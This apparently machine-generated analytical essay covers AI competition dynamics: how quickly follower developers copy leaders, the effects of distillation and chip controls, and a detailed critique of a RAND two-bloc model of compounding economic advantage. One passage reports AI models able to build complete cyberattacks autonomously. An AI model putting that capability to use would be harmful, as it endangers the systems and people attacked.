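The leader keeps the customers whose work is too hard for cheaper models, and much work still is. When Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, none met the standard expected of an employee. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the third quarter of 2026, even as customers switched to cheaper models. Such switching reduces a leader's revenue mainly if the leader stops improving, because cheaper models can then do the tasks it charges most for.

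### What slows followers down

Leaders have published less as their research has become more valuable. When GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest model, an interviewee told ChinaTalk that research had moved behind closed doors and that the gap between open and closed models was widening. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag then fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in 2026. Secrecy therefore didn't stop followers from narrowing the gap, though it may have slowed them.

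In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but the result is awkward for a company that hopes to protect a lead by restricting access. It isn't a clean test of restricted access, because Zhipu AI could have learned from other closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar leap in hacking ability in April and was available to customers.

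American AI companies also want their government to regulate distillation by Chinese rivals, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). The investment firm Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. This is plausible because about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A defence that blocked 95 percent of those would still let 5 billion through. Followers would notice the loss most in areas where they need a lot of varied data.

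Chip controls work differently, because they limit a follower's own research and the size of its models. The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

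Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If each major release arrives 64 days behind the leader, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, a release every six months gives Moonshot an average lag of about five months, rising to eight just before the next release. With one release a year, the lag averages about eight months and rises to fourteen. Each release would probably also arrive further behind, because Moonshot would have done less research. Other Chinese developers could release models in between, but the same rule applies to them.

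Since 2022, China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States 72 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI thinks the gap in AI capability between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own advanced chips.

### Reasons to distrust the lags

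Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The longer lag is the better estimate of how a follower's model will handle unfamiliar work.

A test that has become too easy makes every gap look small. Suppose the leader's model scores 60 percent and the follower's scores 40 percent, and later they score 98 and 96 percent. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2, but the follower's model has gone from making one and a half times as many mistakes as the leader's to making twice as many.

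All these lags are also measured between public models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many of their employees doubt the strongest can be released safely. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead those models are. If a leader finishes a model four months before releasing it and the follower waits only one month, a three-month lag between the releases means a six-month lag between the finished models.

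The gap in ability between two AI developers can grow even when the time lag between them stays constant. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The longest tasks that closed models could handle doubled in length every 5.5 months, so they were 1.74 times as long as the longest that open models could handle. At that ratio, if the leader manages 12-hour tasks, the follower manages about 7-hour tasks. Eleven months later, at the same lag and pace, they would manage 48 and 28 hours, and the absolute gap would have grown from 5 hours to 20. If progress then became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would also rise, to about 3.

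Mozilla's curves also show open models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. An earlier forecast of this kind failed. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended a trend on a similar index and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

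### From a lag to a diffusion rate

Once the gap is steady, the earlier formula for the calendar lag also gives the diffusion rate:

δ = (1 − a/v)/lag

Here a/v is the follower's own research speed as a share of the leader's. The table uses Epoch AI's average of four months and, as an alternative, eight months, the lower end of the range for private benchmarks. It also gives the catch-up times.

| Follower's own research (a/v) | δ per month, 4-month lag | Catch-up time | δ per month, 8-month lag | Catch-up time |
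|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 10.2 months | 11.3% | 20.5 months |
| 30% | 17.5% | 6.9 months | 8.8% | 13.8 months |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5.5 months | 6.3% | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 5% | 4.5 months | 2.5% | 8.9 months |

Estimates of δ range from 2.5 to 22.5 percent a month. The choice of lag changes δ by a factor of 2, and the follower's own research changes it by a factor of 4.5. Gan's 10.6 percent is within the range, but so are values that would lead to very different advice about a pause.

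The difference in computing power roughly indicates which row to use. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, then a/v is about 30 percent, and the follower would learn most of what it needs from the leader. If research speed is less sensitive to computing power, because good ideas matter more than large experiments, a/v is higher and δ lower.

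Chip controls could work well and still hardly affect the published lag. If controls halve the own research of a follower in the 30 percent row with a four-month lag, and δ stays the same, the lag rises only to 4.9 months. But the catch-up time eventually rises from 6.9 months to 10.8, which matters a great deal to a leader that wants room to pause.

None of this works for Anthropic and OpenAI. Two developers that do research at the same speed can stay level whether or not they copy each other, so a near-tie is compatible with any δ.

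Better evidence may come if the leaders do keep their strongest models to themselves, because the best public models would then stop improving. If Chinese developers slowed down as they approached the level of those public models, δ would be high and their own research weak. If they kept their pace and passed that level, most of their progress would have come from their own research.

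## Combine the estimates in a model of two competitors

Better AI may help a leader build even better AI, while followers copy it and a shortage of chips limits how widely either side can use it. These forces act at the same time and affect one another, so an analyst who only adds up separate estimates can't tell whether a lead will grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, combines these forces in one model.

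The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can do any work a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead and the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't mean the leader could take over the world. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military dominance.

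### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks the gaps between the two blocs in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Technology is how productive each bloc's methods are, including its AI. Deployment is how much work AI does across the economy, and hardware is the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. This log gap is 0 when the two levels are equal, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much and 4.6 when it has a hundred times as much. Doubling the log gap squares the ratio, for example from 2 to 4 and then to 16.

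At the start, the leader also has an outside advantage that pushes all three gaps apart for 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

where y is the log gap in income. (The λ and β in the earlier formula for software returns are different quantities.)

| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations, per year |
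|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if followers catch up, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
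| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A self-feedback of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The leader learns only from AI that it can run, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the last term of the second equation pulls the deployment gap back down.

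When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z. A leader with twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment then has four times its income. If investment responds slowly, the income ratio starts at about 2.6 and approaches four as the leader builds up other capital. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z.

### The test for the simplest case

With plentiful hardware and fast investment, the first two equations no longer depend on the third:

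dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

Suppose both gaps grow at the same rate s. Then s·x = λx·x + β·z and s·z = ρ·x + λz·z, which rearrange to (s − λx)·x = β·z and (s − λz)·z = ρ·x. Multiplying these together and cancelling x·z gives

(s − λx)(s − λz) = β·ρ

This quadratic has two solutions for s. They add up to λx + λz, and their product is λx·λz − β·ρ. The gaps shrink from any starting point only if both solutions are negative, which requires

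λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition means that the two gaps, taken together, tend to close by themselves. The second means that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology widens its use. A lead can therefore grow even when followers tend to catch up in both technology and deployment, if the loop is stronger.

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, both self-feedbacks are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The self-feedbacks sum to −0.4, which meets the first condition, but their product, 0.04, is less than βρ, 0.81, so the example fails the second. The quadratic becomes (s + 0.2)² = 0.81, so s is 0.7 or −1.1. The term with the positive s comes to dominate, and the log gaps then double about once a year.

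That pace can't last, because in this example deployment soon outruns hardware. The gaps in technology and hardware then drive each other, and the same derivation gives a second test:

λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ

The flywheel fails this test too, but its growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.15. If the leader starts with twice the follower's technology, deployment and hardware, its income reaches 100 times the follower's in about six years. With unlimited hardware, this would take less than two years.

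The "stable gap" example has self-feedbacks of −0.15, with β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4. It fails the simple test because the product of the self-feedbacks, 0.0225, is less than βρ, 0.08. With unlimited hardware, the gaps would grow at 0.13 a year. With scarce hardware, they would shrink at 0.02 a year and take about 32 years to halve. Raising μ slightly, from 0.05 to 0.065, would make them grow again.

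| Sytsma's example | Growth rate with unlimited hardware | Long-run growth rate in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Development flywheel | +0.70 | +0.15 |

In the "intelligence explosion" example, λx is only 0.1, and the loop between technology and deployment is weak (β and ρ are also 0.1). Its gaps therefore grow about as fast as the flywheel's do once hardware limits the flywheel. Hardware doesn't limit the intelligence explosion, because strong reinvestment (μ = 0.15) keeps its hardware gap larger than its deployment gap.

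### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. Each run covered 20 years. The table shows how often the gaps tended to close and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Length of head start | Gaps tend to close, fast investment | Gaps tend to close, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
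|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed, because the growth rate s in the equations doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If s is 0.15, doubling the initial log gap brings every later milestone forward by about four and a half years. If s is negative, the larger gap takes longer to disappear.

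In the remaining runs, about 28 percent, the gaps tended to grow, but the leader's income didn't reach 100 times the follower's. After 20 years it averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. A lead that grows in theory may therefore matter little over the period a government plans for. By contrast, if a leader earned 100 times as much as the follower and put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware each year.

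Technology reinforced itself (a positive λx) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware and 2 depended on the flywheel. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

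Sytsma then reran the simulations in which the gap had reached a hundredfold, this time letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold through year 20.

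| Follower's response | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial does poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because of how Sytsma defined the policy. Weak, medium and strong denial lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The positive values of λx run from 0 to 0.5, so these reductions make 4, 8 and 12 percent of them negative, close to the success rates in the table. A follower that could lower λx by 0.25 would make half of them negative, but the simulations don't show whether any real policy could do that.

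Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In a linear model, however, whether a policy makes the growth rate negative doesn't depend on the size of the gap, as long as hardware doesn't switch between scarce and plentiful. Acting early helps mainly because the leader is then further from the hundredfold mark and the end of year 20. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked nearly as well when the follower started somewhat later, while tripling denial's strength at the fivefold mark raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

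### How far the ranges decide the result

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5 percent of draws. All of these draws fail both tests. The simple test, for example, requires λx·λz to exceed β·ρ, which is impossible when λx is positive because λz is always negative. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that most runs would diverge.

The ranges also largely determine the rest of the result. With scarce hardware, about 20 percent of all possible draws pass the second test, almost exactly the share that converged. With plentiful hardware, only about 5 percent would pass the first test.

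Ecologists met the same problem decades ago. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) recounts how Robert May showed that randomly connected ecosystems become less stable as they grow, unless each species limits its own numbers more strongly. Yet real ecosystems persist. *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) points out that the share of random systems that are stable depends on how much of the chosen distribution falls in the stable region, so choosing a different distribution can change the share even if the real system is the same.

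Anyone who disagrees with Sytsma's range for λx can reweight the results. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The table varies only the chance that technology reinforces itself.

| Chance that λx is positive | Gaps tend to close | Gaps tend to grow, but income stays below hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
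|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma) | 21% | 28% | 51% |
| 50% | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| 25% | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| 10% | 51% | 37% | 13% |
| 0% | 56% | 38% | 5% |

The upper limit of 0.5 is also doubtful. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress, which implies growth of about 1.4 a year on a log scale. If automated research made progress four times as fast, half of that progress counted, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed survived copying, the log gap in technology would widen by about 0.53 a year. But the model treats this yearly increase as a feedback coefficient and multiplies it by the log gap. The two calculations agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times the follower's. At a hundredfold gap, a feedback of 0.5 widens the log gap by 2.3 a year.

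A steady 0.53 a year would give the leader a hundred times the follower's technology in under nine years. But the gap wouldn't accelerate, and any further catch-up by the follower could hold it at a fixed size. The calculation therefore supports a strong outside advantage better than strong self-feedback.

Sytsma's simulations are useful for reasoning about an uncertain system, and Sytsma doesn't claim that they forecast anything. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes computer experiments of this kind from models that predict, and notes that people often confuse the two. The simulations show that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, though this is harder to achieve than with one. About half the runs ended in extreme dominance, but that share depends on the ranges Sytsma used and shouldn't be read as a probability.

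### Straight lines and missing reactions

The model is linear, so its feedbacks are equally strong whatever the size of the gap. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, gaps that grow without limit in this model would instead settle at a "very large, but finite" size.

The size of the lasting gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap grows. Suppose the technology self-feedback is 0.1 when the competitors are level and falls by 0.01 for each unit of log gap. The log gap then settles at 10, with the leader's technology about 22,000 times as good as the follower's. If the feedback falls by 0.05 per unit, the log gap settles at 2, and the leader's technology is about seven times as good. Both cases fail the linear test, but the second would be much easier for a follower to tolerate. If the gap is very large, the follower might also find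 the leader's methods too advanced to copy, which would weaken catch-up instead.

The model also leaves out third countries and alliances. Suppose the leader has 2 units and two followers have 1 each. If the followers pool everything they have, the gap disappears. Competitors that are exactly level stay level in the model even if the feedbacks are strong, although any new lead would grow. An alliance can therefore undo a head start without changing any parameter, but the followers have to stay allied for as long as the feedbacks last.

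Sytsma's model, like Davidson's post for Forethought, covers only economic forces and leaves out military intervention. It has no trade in goods between the blocs, so the follower can't benefit from buying the leader's AI. It also assumes that AI does what its operators intend, so the leader never has to stop for safety reasons.

The model also assumes that hardware improves technology only through deployment. This omission matters more for AI developers, who also use chips directly for research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If software improves tenfold a year, a difference that large would add roughly 0.9 to β when hardware is scarce.

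### Fill in ranges for AI

The model's most important parameter, λx, combines two quantities from the earlier estimates, software returns (r) and the diffusion rate (δ). Let g be the yearly growth of software on a log scale. Under the growth law, the leader's software grows faster than the follower's by about (p − 1)·g times the log gap, as long as the gap is small. Learning from the leader closes δ times the gap. Therefore

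λx = (p − 1)·g − δ

If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, p − 1 equals 1 − 1/r.

Tenfold progress a year makes g about 2.3, and an r of 1.2 makes p − 1 about 0.17, so g(p − 1) is about 0.4. Gan's illustrative δ of 10.6 percent a month is about 1.3 a year, which makes λx about 0.4 − 1.3, or −0.9. The true figure today is probably lower, because the formula assumes that AI does all the research.

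That is three times as strong as the fastest catch-up in Sytsma's simulations, −0.30. The lags of AI followers imply a δ of 2.5 to 22.5 percent a month, or 0.3 to 2.7 a year, so the slowest catch-up in that range matches Sytsma's fastest. The two ranges may be compatible, because Sytsma's describes whole economies and comes from studies of how quickly research knowledge loses its value, at around 15 percent a year. A country can obtain a good AI model within months and still take decades to reorganise its factories around it. Before choosing a range, the analyst has to decide whether to model the gap in AI models or the gap between economies.

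To compare AI models, we set λx at −0.9 and the other parameters near the middle of Sytsma's ranges, with λz and λh at −0.2, μ at 0.05, and β and ρ at 0.5. When hardware is scarce, the gaps shrink by about 12 percent a year. When it is plentiful, they grow by about 6 percent a year, so the log gap takes eleven years to double.

Which case applies depends on hardware as well as on demand for AI. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times China's computing power, a log gap of 2.2. In the model, American deployment could reach nine times China's before a shortage of hardware limited it. The lead could therefore grow slowly for some years and then begin to shrink.

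### Find what flips the verdict

The next step is to vary each quantity until the conclusion changes. The table starts from the case with scarce hardware, in which the gaps shrink. The last column lists what an analyst could observe.

| Quantity | Starting value | Range | Gaps grow if | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rate (δ) | 1.3 a year | 0.3 to 2.7 | it is below 0.55 | Followers keep their pace as they near the leader |
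| Software returns (r) | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2 | it is above 1.9 | Software doubles faster each time on a fixed stock of chips |
| Pace of software progress | Tenfold a year | Up to 8 times as fast | it is 2.9 times as fast | Capability indexes accelerate without more chips |
| Learning from use (β) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | it is above 2.7 | A model trained with user data far outperforms one trained without it |
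| Reinvestment (μ) | 0.05 | 0.003 to 0.1 | it is above 0.13 | Extra income goes mostly into chips and data centres |
| Hardware self-feedback (λh) | −0.2 | −0.37 to −0.10 | it is above −0.08 | The ratio of computing power barely falls when spending is equal |

Only the first three can reverse the conclusion within their ranges, and all three act through λx. Adding Parrack's direct effect of chips on research would raise the critical diffusion rate from 0.55 to about 0.84 a year (from 4.6 to 7 percent a month), but wouldn't reverse the conclusion by itself.

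The least certain part is how diffusion changes when research speeds up. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, the median in Forethought's simulations. If followers learn no faster than before, the gaps grow whenever r is above about 1.06, as it is in most central estimates. If followers also learn eight times as fast, the gaps grow only when r is above about 2.2. The most useful measurement is therefore how long followers now take to reproduce new methods, and whether that time is falling as leaders automate more of their research.

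### Common errors

The table above changes only one parameter at a time, so it misses what happens when several change together. The gaps still shrink if δ falls to 0.9 a year or if software progress doubles in speed, but they grow if both happen. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) calculates that varying ten inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored. Sytsma avoided this mistake by drawing all the parameters together, though independent draws can pair values that would rarely occur together in practice.

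Honest ranges may produce a forecast too wide to please whoever asked for it, and Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to narrow them. An analyst should write down each range, and the reason for it, before running the model. β and ρ have no historical precedent, so Sytsma's range of 0 to 1 is reasonable, but its midpoint isn't evidence of their true values.

Mixing units can distort the model's results. A diffusion rate of 0.106 a month is about 1.27 a year, more than four times as strong as a rate of 0.30 a year. Similarly, a log gap of 2 is a ratio of 7.4, so entering a ratio of 2 as a log gap of 2 greatly exaggerates the head start.

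An estimate of how much of a lead survives copying already includes diffusion, so subtracting δ from it counts diffusion twice and makes the lead look weaker than it is. Similarly, lags between released models already reflect the leader's advantage in chips, so adding that advantage separately would count it twice.

Tests that have become too easy understate the gap between competitors because scores reach a ceiling, so an estimate of λx based on them will be too low. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a comparison in which models trained with constant investment eventually converge, on a few common measures, with models trained with exponentially growing investment.

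**Treating an outside push as feedback.** New limits on the follower's access to chips may widen the gap for a year or two. If the analyst fits λx to those years, the estimate may be positive, and the model will predict that the lead will keep growing by itself. To avoid this, the analyst should estimate the effect of the limits separately and check whether the gap keeps widening after the follower has adjusted to them.
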